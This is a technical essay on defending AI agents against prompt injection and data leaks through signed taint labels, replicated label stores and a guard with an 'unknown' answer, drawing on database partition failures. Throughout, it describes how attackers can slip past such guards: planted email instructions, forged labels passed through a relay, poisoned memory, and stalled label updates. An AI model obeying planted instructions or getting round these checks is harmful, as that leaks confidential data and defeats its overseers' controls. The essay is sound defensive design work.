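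The researchers tested this with 24 attack emails whose instructions reached the agents only when a tool extracted them. With no defence, all 24 attacks succeeded. A keyword scanner and a pattern-matching filter each let 15 through. The full defence stopped all 24, but so did a simple taint tracker with unsigned labels. The test is therefore good evidence that tracking origins works better than scanning text, but it doesn't show any benefit from signatures or a ledger.

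The evidence for those comes from tests in which the researchers removed one component at a time:

| Version | Simple attack | Genuine label from unrelated data | Forged label through an untrusted relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| No marking of untrusted results | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| No signatures | Blocked | Blocked | Leaked |
| No ledger | Blocked | Leaked | Blocked |
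| No check before critical calls | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

In the forged-label attack, a relaying agent changed "untrusted" to "trusted" before the record reached a guard on another system. That guard had no ledger, so it could detect the change only by checking the signature. In the genuine-label attack, an agent that had read planted instructions called a tool that exports secrets. It passed a harmless configuration value with a properly signed "trusted" label as the argument. The signature was valid, and only the ledger linked the call to the planted instructions.

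The researchers did not test these two attacks together. If a compromised agent sends a genuine but unrelated label to a remote guard that lacks the ledger, the signature will be valid and the guard will have no other record to check. Based on the table, the data should leak. So besides a signed label on each piece of data, the gateway at Ana's firm needs a signed label for the whole context, tied to the call it is checking.

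Some of the defence's defaults are risky too. It marks a result untrusted only if the tool that produced it is on a list of decoding tools or received inputs already marked untrusted. When the researchers left a decoder off the list, the attack succeeded. To protect against ordinary prompt injection, an operator would have to add every source of outside text to the list, including Ana's mail reader. The ledger is also held in memory, and each server process makes its own key. After a restart, the new process would have no record that untrusted text had entered a context, so a call that referred to no earlier records could pass.

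The agents ran on a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The model's size hardly affects the blocking results, because ordinary code makes those decisions. But it limits what the study can establish about usefulness, as does having only three legitimate tasks. The defence wrongly blocked one of them, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image, until an authorised person cleared the number. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that paraphrases an instruction to another agent through a channel outside the layer.

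Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Creating and checking a signature took about 17 microseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for a typical tool call. The ledger search took 0.07 milliseconds for a chain of 10 dependent results and 6.6 milliseconds for a chain of 1,000.

### Labels on stored data

A label has to last as long as its data, even after the session that produced the data has ended. ZombieAgent showed that a stranger's text could stay in ChatGPT's memory after the original chat had ended.

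Files are hard to keep labeled because people and programs move them around. Many file systems can store a label beside a file as an extended attribute, which survives renaming, but copying, archiving or uploading the file often drops it. If the labels are in a separate database indexed by file path, renaming a file breaks its link to the label. Indexing by a fingerprint of the contents finds exact copies anywhere, but changing one character produces a new fingerprint. A kernel monitor can help by copying labels whenever a program reads one file and writes another, as long as it also saves the labels to disk.

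GitHub works out a file's label from its location instead of storing it. This is safe for confidentiality if a guard checks every write. Suppose only Ana and Ben may read a paragraph, and the guard allows it into a repository only if the repository has no other readers. Anyone who later reads it there was already allowed to. But if the repository's owner then adds Cho, the location label widens and Cho gains access to the paragraph.

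Integrity is less safe. GitHub's code treats files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can change them, but an agent working for a collaborator can change them too. An outsider could send an email telling Ana's assistant to save public text, containing further instructions, in a private repository. The "permitted flow" rule would allow this, since anyone may read public text. The next time an agent opened the file, the attacker's instructions would be labelled trusted. To prevent this, a guard has to refuse the write or store the untrusted label with the file.

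An assistant's memory is easier to manage because usually only one program writes to it. That program should save each entry and its label in a single operation, since a crash between two writes could leave an entry with no label. If the assistant condenses ten entries into one, the new entry needs the join of all ten labels.

A cache must check data when it comes out as well as when it goes in. If the firm's document cache holds a page that Ana requested, it must confirm that Ben may read the page before giving him the stored copy. It must also return the page's label so that Ben's assistant can add that label to its context label.

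A delayed task should start with the label of the request that created it and add the labels of whatever it reads. The guard should check the task each time it sends something, because the task's label may have changed since the guard approved it.

Stored labels can also go out of date. If a label lists Ana and Ben by name and Ben leaves the firm, the list is wrong. A reference such as "current readers of contract 17" would stay current, but it could expose old text. Suppose the firm removes a confidential price from the contract and publishes the rest. An old note that quotes the price would now appear public, because its label refers to a document that anyone may read. The reference should therefore identify the revision the text came from. Publishing a later revision shouldn't loosen labels on text from earlier ones unless someone deliberately declassifies that text.

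### Tracking what an outside service may return

Outside services rarely preserve a customer's labels, so GAAP, an environment for running agents, keeps the history on the user's side. Its disclosure log, which persists across tasks, records each private item the agent sends out, who received it, when, and in which tool call (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*).

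When a service returns data, GAAP assumes the reply may contain anything the agent has ever sent to that service. Write D(*s*) for the items in the log for service *s*, and N(*s*) for items that someone has annotated as never coming back, such as a password. Data from *s* may then contain

D(*s*) \ N(*s*)

which means everything in D(*s*) except the items in N(*s*). Before GAAP passes the data to another recipient, the user must have allowed that recipient to have every item in this set.

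Suppose Ana let her assistant send the contract to a translation service in March. In May, in an unrelated task, the assistant downloads a glossary from the same service and tries to email it to Cho. The log records that the service has the contract, so GAAP would ask Ana whether Cho may have the contract. The same method covers files, because GAAP treats a file path as a recipient. If one task writes a social security number to a file, any later task that reads the file gets data marked with that number.

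Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks with three injected attacks that tried to leak a phone number or social security number. None succeeded. Without protection, the most widely applicable attack succeeded in 75% of tasks. When there was no attack, GAAP completed 76.0% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for an unprotected agent. The difference was larger on AgentDojo, where GAAP completed 64.6% and the unprotected agent 80.1%. These results mostly concern tracking within a task. The only evidence for tracking across tasks is one demonstration, in which a user had allowed a secret file into a remote database. When a later task tried to email results from the database, GAAP asked whether the recipient could have the file.

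GAAP stores the user's answers, so it sends fewer prompts over time. Across the 20 tasks, it needed 55 permissions, grouped into 39 prompts. When the researchers erased the answers after each task, it needed 85 permissions in 58 prompts. Even 39 prompts for 20 tasks is a lot, given how quickly people stop reading approval requests. Stanley and colleagues note that a new user would get the most prompts.

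The log has no entry for anything the user uploads without GAAP. It also grows indefinitely, and deleting an old entry removes the warning it would have produced. GAAP tracks confidentiality but not integrity, so a poisoned memory entry could still change what the agent does as long as no private data goes to the wrong place. GAAP's great advantage is that the outside service doesn't have to cooperate.

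### A label record for Ana's assistant

Ana's assistant needs a record that the gateway can check without having handled the reads. Suppose it has read the outsider's email and opened the contract, and now asks to email the contract to the outsider. The laptop's tracking program would attach this record to the request:

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | `ana-mail-0412` | Connects reads and sends that belong to the same piece of work |
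| Origin | Tracking program on Ana's laptop | Identifies who assigned the label, so the gateway can apply a minimum for that source |
| Label | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} | Gives the guard the context label for its policy |
| Parents | Ana's request; email 881; contract 17, revision 4 | Lists the records that the label combines |
| Version | 3 | Counts changes to the context, so the gateway can detect an old copy |
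| Signature | Computed over the other fields and the full tool call | Reveals changes to the record or its use with another call |

The host supplies the task field. It can travel in `_meta`, where Model Context Protocol already places trace identifiers, but it needs its own value, separate from the trace identifier, because a trace often covers only one operation.

Each parent is a record of the same form. The mail server supplies the one for email 881, labelled (untrusted, public), and the file server supplies the one for the contract, labelled (trusted, {Ana, Ben}). Ana's request is (trusted, public). The gateway can fetch these records and recompute the join:

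(trusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, {Ana, Ben}) = (untrusted, {Ana, Ben})

When the request arrives, the gateway takes these steps:

1. It verifies the signature with the laptop's public key.
2. It checks that the task belongs to the user who is logged in.
3. It checks that the version is no lower than the highest it has recorded for the task.
4. It fetches the parents and checks that the label is at least as strict as their join.
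5. It applies the policy, which blocks the email because both rules fail.

Signing the full call protects against the combined attack that *Agentic AI Defense* did not test. If a compromised relay attached a genuine record from an earlier, harmless email to this one, the signature would not match this email's recipient and text. The laptop and gateway must convert the call to the same standard form before signing or checking it. Otherwise, a harmless change, such as reordering the fields, would also invalidate the signature.

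The version number protects against a different fault, the reuse of an outdated label. Suppose Ana's laptop crashes and restores a backup of the task made before the assistant opened the contract. The laptop would then sign version 2, with a label of (untrusted, public). If the gateway had already recorded version 3, it would reject the older one. However, two sub-agents working in parallel could each produce a different version 4, and comparing version numbers wouldn't show how to merge them.

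Public-key signatures suit this design better than the HMACs in *Agentic AI Defense*. An HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so any service that could check Ana's labels could also forge them. The assistant's shell must not have access to the laptop's private key, or a planted command could sign a false record. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a general scheme for signing MCP messages and detecting replays. It is an individual's draft, not yet a standard, but a firm could use something similar for this field.

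A valid signature doesn't show that the record is complete. If a shell command read the payroll file and nothing recorded the read, the file would be missing from the parents, but every check would still pass. The record carries information between components, but monitoring is still needed to collect that information.

When the assistant saves a note, the program should store the record with it. If a task reads the note next month, that task gets its own identifier and lists the note as a parent, so the old label still applies even though the old task has ended. If the firm learns after an attack that email 881 was malicious, an administrator can use the parent lists to find every note, file and message that descends from it.

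The record itself can reveal private information. An outside translation service that received a list of readers and document names would learn that contract 17 exists and that Ana and Ben are involved. The gateway should therefore remove the record before a call leaves the firm. It then has to create a new record for the reply, with the outside service as its origin. The service might return data the firm has sent it, so the reply's label should be at least as strict as the join of the gateway's minimum label for that service and the labels of all the firm's data that it might return.

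## What split-brain failures teach about replicated labels

Ana's label record is simple while one laptop writes it and one gateway checks it. A firm with many agents would keep several copies of such records, called replicas, so that one crash doesn't stop everyone's work. Replicas can end up with different contents when the network between them fails. Database engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, and much of what they learned applies to labels.

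### A 43-second break in GitHub's network

In a network partition, some machines in a system can't communicate with others, though all of them keep running. This can lead to split-brain, in which each separated part acts as if it alone were in charge. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a 43-second partition that disrupted the service for just over 24 hours.

GitHub ran its main databases in a data centre on the US East Coast. Each database had a primary, which accepted changes, and many replicas, which copied the primary and answered most reads. A program called Orchestrator, running at several sites, chose the primaries. On 21 October 2018, maintenance on optical equipment cut the data centre off from GitHub's East Coast network hub.

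1. Orchestrator's nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach each other. They formed a majority without the main data centre and began appointing new primaries on the West Coast.
2. The connection came back, and GitHub's applications started sending changes to the new primaries.
3. The East Coast servers still held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, so each coast had data that the other lacked.

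Engineers couldn't safely switch back to the East Coast databases because the West Coast ones soon had more than 30 minutes of new changes. They put data integrity ahead of a quick recovery, so they kept those changes, rebuilt the East Coast databases largely from backups and paused some services. Few changes existed only on the East Coast (954 on one of the busiest clusters), but engineers had to examine them separately and expected to contact users about some of them.

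The vote worked as Orchestrator's configuration specified, and only one side could appoint new primaries. But the vote didn't give those primaries the changes they had missed. If these databases had held label records, and Ana's assistant had opened the contract during those few seconds, the new primary would have had no record of the read.

The recovery caused two more problems that could affect labels. Dozens of read replicas lagged hours behind the primaries, so users got old or new data depending on which replica they reached. A guard that checked a lagging replica would miss hours of reads. GitHub's system also dropped about 200,000 webhook messages (automatic notifications to other services) because they had waited in a queue past an internal time limit. Label updates could expire in the same way.

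### How databases fail when the network splits

GitHub's outage was unusually visible. For *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (2018), Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues studied 136 failures in 25 widely used systems, including MongoDB, Redis and Kafka. They took 88 failures from public issue trackers, 16 from reports by the testing project Jepsen and 32 from their own tests of seven systems. They searched the trackers for terms such as "split-brain", kept tickets from 2011 onwards, and excluded minor tickets and any failure that a simple crash could also cause.

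They classified 80% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, for example by losing data. Their per-system counts give a slightly lower figure, 104 of 136, or 76%. In 90% of the failures, the client received no error or warning, and the warnings in the remaining cases were confusing. In 21% of the failures, the damage lasted after the network recovered.

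The sample leans towards serious failures because the researchers excluded minor tickets and included 32 failures from their own tests, 30 of them catastrophic. Without those tests, 74 of the 104 failures (71%) are catastrophic. The study also starts from known failures, so it can't show how often a partition causes one. It's still strong evidence that when a partition does cause a replicated system to fail, the failure is usually silent.

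Isolating a single machine was enough to cause 88% of the failures. Some of these were also among the 29% that involved a partial partition, in which two groups of machines can't reach each other but a third can reach both. In *Partial Network Partitioning* (2022), Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues later studied such failures in 13 systems and traced most of them to design flaws. In Ana's firm, the laptop might reach every replica of the label store while the replicas couldn't reach one another. Her assistant would keep working normally, with no sign that its label records were diverging.

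About 40% of the failures involved leader election, and the most common flaw in these was having two leaders at once. In MongoDB, VoltDB and RethinkDB, an isolated leader could no longer change data but kept answering reads from its own copy. Many applications can tolerate an occasional out-of-date answer, but a label guard can't, because it reads the label record to decide whether to send an email.

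### Quorums, leases and fencing tokens

The usual protection against two leaders is a quorum, a minimum number of replicas that must take part before the system acts. A majority quorum requires more than half of them. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so the two sides of a partition can't both have a majority, and the smaller side has to stop.

A lease gives one process control for a limited time, so that a crashed holder doesn't keep control forever. Suppose copy 1 of Ana's gateway holds the lease on her task and keeps the task's labels. If copy 1 stops responding, copy 2 can take over once the lease expires.

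But copy 1 may only have paused. Hazelcast's *Network Partitioning* warns that a long enough pause in a process can look like a partition to the other processes. When copy 1 resumes, it may continue as if it still held the lease. Kleppmann (2016) explains that checking the expiry time just before acting doesn't solve this, because the process could pause between the check and the action. Messages can also arrive late. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

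Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a process acquires the lease. Suppose one client gets token 33 and pauses. Its lease expires, and a second client gets token 34 and writes to the storage server. When the first client resumes and tries to write with token 33, the server rejects the write because it has already processed token 34. Many systems similarly number each leader's period of control and call the number an epoch or a term.

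Ana's firm could have its outgoing mail relay check these tokens. Suppose copy 1 pauses with token 33, and copy 2 takes over with token 34 and records that the assistant opened the contract. If copy 1 then resumes and approves an email based on its old record, the relay will reject the approval only if it has already received token 34. Copy 2 may not have approved any mail by then, so it needs to register its token with the relay before it records its first read.

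Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, which manages a lock across several independent servers running the Redis data store. A client holds the lock if a majority of the servers grant it. In one of his examples, a client obtains the lock on servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward and the lock expires there early, so a second client can obtain it on C, D and E. Both clients now appear to hold the lock.

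Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock, replied (antirez, 2016). He agreed that Redis should use a clock that can't jump. He also pointed out that a Redlock client checks the time before and after requesting the lock, so it discards a lock that arrives too late. A pause after the second check is still dangerous, but he argued that this is true of every lock that expires.

His main objection was that fencing needs a resource that can reject old tokens. He argued that a strict lock may be unnecessary if the resource can do that, and that people often use locks to protect things that can't reject tokens, such as outside services or physical objects. This is a serious limit for agents because an outsider's mail server will accept the contract whatever token comes with it. The firm therefore has to check tokens at a relay it controls and block every route around the relay.

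For labels, Kleppmann has the better argument about Redlock. He distinguishes locks that save work, where an occasional failure does little harm, from locks that prevent serious errors. A label guard needs the second kind, since one badly timed pause can leak a contract. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later summary on Sanfilippo's own site, also recommends fencing or a consensus system where a failed lock would be catastrophic.

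### What the CAP theorem rules out

Quorums and leases prevent conflicting decisions by making some machines stop. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a cost of this kind is unavoidable, and Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it. The result, known as the CAP theorem, uses three precise definitions:

- **Atomic consistency:** all operations fit into one order in which each seems to happen at a single instant. A read that starts after a write has finished can't return the older value.
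- **Availability:** every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets a response.
- **Partition tolerance:** the other two properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

The theorem applies to an asynchronous network, in which machines have no clocks and messages can take any length of time. It states that no algorithm can implement a read/write data object there that guarantees both availability and atomic consistency in all fair executions, including those in which the network loses messages. (In a fair execution, roughly, no working machine stays idle forever when it has something to do.)

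The proof can use Ana's label record as its data object. Suppose the replicas are split into two groups and the network loses every message between them. The record starts as "nothing read". A replica in the first group changes it to "contract read", and availability requires this write to finish. A guard then requests the record from a replica in the second group. Availability requires a response, but this replica has received exactly what it would have received if the write had never happened. It must therefore return "nothing read", which breaks atomic consistency.

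Gilbert and Lynch prove the same result for machines that can measure time, on a network that either delivers a message within a known time limit or loses it. But timeouts let a system give consistent answers whenever the network loses no messages, and detect when its answers might be inconsistent. A guard needs to detect this so that it can report an error instead of failing silently.

A firm can't choose to have no partitions, so the usual summary of CAP as a choice of two properties out of three is misleading. When a partition occurs, a guard has to give up either consistency or availability, and giving up consistency could leak the contract. Gilbert and Lynch note that a system that ignores every request is trivially consistent. A guard that refused every email would likewise be safe but useless. The practical problem is to find the questions a guard can still answer during a partition.

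### Merging marks by union

The CAP theorem concerns an object that a write can change to any value. Taint marks are easier to handle because they only accumulate. Each replica can store a task's record as a set of the sources it has read, and never remove an entry. Suppose two replicas lose contact and then reconnect:

{Ana's request, email 881} ∪ {Ana's request, contract 17} = {Ana's request, email 881, contract 17}

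The context label is the join of these sources' labels, (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}). The replicas merge their records by union, so they get the same set even if records arrive in a different order or more than once. They don't need a leader or accurate clocks to do this.

This structure is a grow-only set, one of the simplest conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs). *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes CRDTs as data types whose state moves in only one direction through a lattice. Labels fit this description because joining can only make them stricter.

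Union also resolves the conflict when two sub-agents each produce a different version 4 of Ana's record. The laptop can combine their lists of parents, join their labels and sign the result as version 5. Some databases Alquraan and colleagues studied instead kept the copy with the latest timestamp or the longest log, and lost changes that most replicas had stored. If a guard kept only the later version 4, it could lose the contract's label.

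Union guarantees that the replicas will agree once they have exchanged everything. Until then they may disagree, and the exchange may not finish until an hour after the assistant asked to send the contract.

### Why allowing an email takes more information than refusing it

Hellerstein and Alvaro ask which programs can give consistent results without coordination, which means making machines wait for one another before they act. The answer is the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program *P* is monotonic if, for any sets of input *S* and *T*,

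*S* ⊆ *T* implies *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*)

Giving a monotonic program more input can add to its output but can't remove any of it. The theorem states that a program can run across several machines with consistent results and no coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means that the outcome doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. This requirement is weaker than Gilbert and Lynch's, and a monotonic program can meet it while staying available during a partition.

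Two of Hellerstein and Alvaro's examples show the difference. In a deadlock, transactions wait for one another in a circle, so none can finish. A machine that finds such a circle can report it immediately, because learning about more transactions won't remove it. Garbage collection deletes objects that a program no longer refers to. A machine that finds no reference to an object can't safely delete it until it establishes that it has heard from all the other machines, because one of them may hold a reference.

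Hellerstein and Alvaro don't discuss security labels, so applying their theorem to taint is an inference. "The agent has read something untrusted" is like the deadlock, since one record proves it and no later record can disprove it. "The agent has read nothing untrusted" is like garbage collection, since it can appear true at a replica with no records and turn out to be false when the record of email 881 arrives.

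Kolluri and colleagues' policy, which allows a send that satisfies either of two rules, follows the same pattern. Let *S* be the set of read records available to the guard and *p* the proposed recipient. The guard refuses if

(some source in *S* is untrusted) and (some source in *S* excludes *p* from its readers)

Both conditions stay true as *S* grows, so any replica can issue this refusal without contacting the others. The guard can allow the email only if either every source the agent has read is trusted or *p* may read every one of them. A replica can't confirm either of these until it has all the records.

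*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem and analyses systems that can't take back their outputs. In one example, three people vote for candidate *a* or *b*. After one vote for each, a system can report that nobody has a majority so far, since a later result can build on that report. To announce that there will be no winner, it has to close the polls, ruling out the third vote. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable choice a commitment. By the same reasoning, allowing an email to be sent is a commitment that no record of an earlier read is still on its way.

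A replica can sometimes tell that it has every update without contacting the others. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shop whose servers may receive a customer's basket changes in different sequences. If the checkout message reaches a server before some of the changes, the order will be wrong. They have the customer's browser attach a list of every change to the checkout message, so that a server can wait until it has processed them all.

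The parents field in Ana's label record can serve as this kind of list. Once a gateway replica has the record for every listed source, it can check the email without contacting the other replicas. This works only if the list is complete, so it doesn't protect against unrecorded reads.

### Three replicas of Ana's record

If no single component can supply a complete list, the guard can consult a quorum. Suppose there are *n* replicas, the system stores each read record on *w* of them, and the guard consults *r* of them before a send. The two groups must share at least one replica if

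*w* + *r* > *n*

With three replicas, if the system stores a record on two and the guard consults two, the guard always finds the record, because only one replica lacks it. If the system stores the record on one replica and the guard consults one chosen at random, the guard misses it two times in three.

| Replicas that store the record | Replicas the guard consults | Chance of missing the record |
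|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

As with the four-copy gateway, the last row understates the risk, because the guard needs two records to refuse the theft. If the system places them independently, a random replica has both with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the contract leaks with probability 8/9.

Storing labels on all three replicas makes sends quick to check, but a single failed replica stops the agent from reading anything. Storing them on two and consulting two keeps working when any one replica fails. The guard takes the union of the labels from both, so unlike an ordinary database, it doesn't have to determine which copy is newer.

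This arrangement is safe only if two replicas confirm that they have stored a record before the agent receives the data. If the agent got the contract's text first, it could request the email before the label arrived. When only one replica confirms, the system should withhold the contract.

The replicas must also keep their records through a restart. If replicas 1 and 2 store the contract's record only in memory and replica 2 restarts, a guard that consults replicas 2 and 3 won't find the record, even though the write and read quorums overlap (2 + 2 > 3). Kleppmann describes the same fault in Redlock, where a server that crashes before saving a lock to disk can grant it again. A replica that has lost its records shouldn't count towards a quorum until it has copied them back from enough of the others.

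### What an isolated replica can answer

Suppose replica 3 loses contact with replicas 1 and 2. The other two still form a majority and can continue as normal. They have a record of everything the agent has read, because the agent never received data whose record was on replica 3 alone. Replica 3 can still answer some requests:

| Request | Records on replica 3 | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Send the contract to the outsider | Email 881 and contract 17 | Refuse, because no later record can change the result |
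| Send the contract to the outsider | Contract 17 only | Undecided, because the agent may or may not have read something untrusted |
| Send a summary to Ben | Email 881 and contract 17 | Undecided, because the agent may also have read a file that Ben can't see |
| Send a summary to Ben, with a signed and complete list of sources | Every source on the list | Allow |
| Store the record of a new read | Any | Keep the record, but withhold the data until a second replica has the record too |

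In the undecided cases, the replica has to refuse for now and report that it can't reach the others. Unlike the first refusal, these may be lifted when the connection returns. If Ana got the same message for both kinds of refusal, she might keep retrying an email that the guard will never allow, or give up on one that would go through in a minute. The full procedure for undecided cases depends on the kind of action the agent is attempting as well as the replicas' records.

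### Where labels differ from database records

Operators can repair many database mistakes afterwards. GitHub saved the stranded changes and later worked out what to do with them. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe shops that sell an item without checking that it's still in stock, and send the customer an apology and a coupon if it isn't. Merging the label records after a leak would help investigators see which document went out and to whom, but the outsider would still have the contract. A method that eventually produces the right records is therefore enough for accumulating marks, but not for deciding whether to allow a send.

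Database failures are mostly accidents, but an attacker may cause a partition or wait for one. Planted instructions could make an agent start hundreds of tool calls to delay the label updates, then request the send. Probabilities like those in the table of three replicas offer little protection, because the attacker can retry until a request reaches a replica without the record. Quorums overlap regardless of luck, timing or how the network loses messages. An attacker who can cut the network could still stop legitimate mail, and users who lose a morning's work to refusals may ask for the guard to be turned off.

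An attacker might also control a replica and make it give false answers. *Distributed Protocols and Heterogeneous Trust* (Sheff, van Renesse and Myers, 2014) uses information-flow labels to track who could falsify an answer and who could block it. If a client accepts the first answer from any of three replicas, it gets one unless all three fail, but any one replica can give it a false answer. If the client waits for three identical answers, it accepts a false one only if all three replicas are corrupt, but any one can block the result.

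Taint marks ease this trade-off because a guard that takes the union of the replicas' answers needs only one honest replica to report each mark. But with three replicas and quorums of two, the replicas that store a mark and those the guard consults may have only one member in common, and if that replica is corrupt, it could hide the mark. To tolerate one corrupt replica, the two groups must share at least two. If *w* of *n* replicas store the mark and the guard consults *r*, then *w* + *r* must be at least *n* + 2. With three replicas, this means that either storing or consulting must involve all three, so one silent replica can block that operation. With four replicas, storing on three and consulting three gives an overlap of at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, and the system keeps working if one replica stays silent. A corrupt replica could also invent marks to cause false refusals, unless the guard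 accepts only signed records.

Declassification causes a different problem because it removes marks from sets that otherwise only grow. Suppose Ana's manager clears the contract for release, and replica 1 deletes its mark. Replica 2 still has the mark, and the next union restores it. Databases have the same fault, and deleted data reappeared in about 7% of the failures that Alquraan and colleagues studied. For labels, this errs on the safe side because it blocks an email that someone has approved.

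A common solution is to keep the original record and add a second one, called a tombstone, that cancels it. Replicas can then merge two grow-only sets, one of marks and one of clearances. A replica that hasn't received a clearance will refuse actions that it could allow, which is safe. Each clearance should name the exact record it cancels, such as the reading of contract 17, revision 4. If it cleared the whole task, it could also cancel a mark that hadn't arrived yet.

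Safely withdrawing a clearance is much harder. If the manager changes her mind, a replica that has received the clearance but not the withdrawal will still allow the email. "Nobody has withdrawn this clearance" is another claim of absence, so either the guard has to check it with a quorum when the email is sent, or the clearance has to cover only one send. Deleting old records to save space is hard for the same reason, because a replica must first confirm that no unfinished task or stored note still depends on them. Hellerstein and Alvaro suggest coordinating the removal of tombstones in the background, where waiting for a slow replica doesn't delay anyone's work.

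## Deciding whether to send when the record may be incomplete

An isolated replica can refuse some emails with certainty, but it can't safely allow any without a complete list of what the agent has read. Without that list, there are requests it can't decide. A guard that can only answer "tainted" or "clean" can easily label these requests "clean" by accident, because searching an empty record gives the same result as searching a complete record that contains no taint.

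### A third answer

The remedy is to let the guard answer "unknown":

| Answer | What the guard has established | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted | The records it has are enough to show that the policy forbids the send | Refuses |
| Shown clean | It has every record, and together they satisfy the policy | Allows |
| Unknown | Neither | Refuses for now and reports what is missing |

Under Kolluri and colleagues' policy, when records are missing, each of the two rules is either already broken or still open. The answer is "tainted" if both are broken and "unknown" if at least one is still open.

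*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) adopts the same default for a related problem, in which an agent may have been compromised after delegating work to other agents. Its model denies the affected request when information about an agent's condition is missing, out of date or impossible to verify. The paper supports the reasoning behind this default with worked examples, but it reports no experiments that would show the default's drawbacks. The ledger in *Agentic AI Defense* also blocks a call when a record behind one of the call's arguments is missing.

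### Taint marks and proofs of cleanliness

The most important design choice is whether the guard blocks a send only when it finds a taint mark, or whenever it lacks proof that the send is clean. If the mark or proof is lost, the first kind of guard allows the send and the second blocks it.

Suppose 5% of records are lost on their way to the guard, and each decision depends on one record. A guard that searches for marks would then allow about 5% of thefts, while a guard that requires proof would wrongly refuse about 5% of harmless emails. Ana can resend a harmless email, but she can't take back a contract. An attacker who can make records disappear could steal the contract if the guard searches for marks, but would be refused if it requires proof.

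A proof of cleanliness is a signed statement of which results have entered the agent's context and their combined label. Ana's label record can serve as one. But a proof describes the context at one moment, and every read changes it.

*Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) shows this with LIO, a Haskell library. LIO gives the running program a current label, which rises with every read just as an agent's context label does. In the paper's example, a system for reviewing conference papers, a reviewer called Clarice has a conflict of interest with one paper. Her program can print to her screen until it reads a review of that paper, after which the same print command fails.

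Ana's assistant is in the same position. At 9:00 it has read only her request, and a proof of (trusted, public) would let it write to anyone. By 9:02 it has read the outsider's email and opened the contract. The proof has to expire whenever the agent receives something new. A five-minute time limit wouldn't ensure this, because both reads happen within those five minutes. The proof should instead state how many results it covers, so that a proof covering four results becomes void when the agent receives a fifth.

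An answer of "tainted" doesn't need to expire in this way, because more reading can't remove taint.

LIO also lets a program have a clearance, which is an upper limit on its current label, and refuses any read that would exceed it. This makes proofs last longer. A task with a clearance of (trusted, public) could never open the contract or the outsider's email, so an old proof of (trusted, public) would still be true in the afternoon. This would suit a narrow job such as posting the firm's opening hours, provided that every read goes through the clearance check.

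### The guard's procedure

The guard can check whether a set of records is complete only if it has the expected count, so the procedure below numbers every result. An epoch is one copy's period of control over the task's records, as in the discussion of fencing tokens.

```
when a new epoch starts:
    store record 0 = label of everything already in the context
    store count = 0

when a tool returns a result:
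    n = count + 1
    store record n = label of the result
    store count = n
    if the store does not confirm both:
        withhold the result, send an alert, and stop
    release the result to the agent

when the agent asks to send something to recipient p:
    if the guard cannot confirm the current epoch and count:
        report "no current count"
        refuse as UNKNOWN
    found   = the records from 0 to count that exist
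    missing = the numbers from 0 to count that have no record
    if missing is not empty:
        report the missing numbers
    if some record in found is untrusted
       and some record in found excludes p:
        refuse as TAINTED
    if missing is not empty:
        refuse as UNKNOWN
    allow
```

As with the replicated records, the guard stores each label before it releases the result. If it crashes before the release, the agent never receives the result, which is inconvenient but leaks nothing. The guard must also process each task's steps one at a time, because two results that arrive together could otherwise get the same number.

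Record 0 carries taint from one epoch to the next. When a new copy of the guard takes over, the agent's context still contains everything it read earlier, so starting from an empty record would lose the label. If the new copy can't establish the old label, it should leave record 0 missing. Every send that isn't already tainted then stays unknown until someone recovers the label.

The guard checks for "tainted" before "unknown" so that Ana doesn't wait for a missing record when the available records already rule out the email. Recovering the missing one wouldn't change that.

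The count needs its own check, because a fault could delete it. If the program treated a missing count as zero, the guard would look for record 0, find it and allow the email as if nothing were missing. This would repeat the original fault in Ana's gateway, where an empty record was treated as a clean one.

Numbering protects only results that get a number, so an agent with a shell still needs a monitor like Flowsh's, which can detect when it has missed a file access.

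### Seven results and six records

Suppose Ana's assistant received seven results this morning, and the task then paused while Ana was in a meeting. The firm's mail server had set a 30-minute lifetime on the label for email 881, and a clean-up program deleted that record during the pause.

| Number | Result | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana's request | trusted, public |
| 1 | Ben's request for a summary | trusted, {Ana, Ben} |
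| 2 | Ana's calendar | trusted, {Ana, Ben, Cho} |
| 3 | Price list | trusted, public |
| 4 | Contract 17 | trusted, {Ana, Ben} |
| 5 | Email 881, from the outsider | missing |
| 6 | Project notes | trusted, {Ana, Ben} |
| 7 | Room bookings | trusted, {Ana, Ben, Cho} |

All the surviving records are trusted. A guard that searches for untrusted marks finds none, so the "trusted action" rule passes and the contract goes to the outsider. A guard that requires all eight records reports that number 5 is missing. Once it recovers the label (untrusted, public) from the mail server, it can decide:

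| Proposed email | Guard that searches for taint | Guard that requires every record | After recovering record 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract to the outsider | Allowed | Unknown | Tainted |
| Summary to Ben | Allowed | Unknown | Shown clean |
| Price list to Cho | Allowed | Unknown | Tainted |

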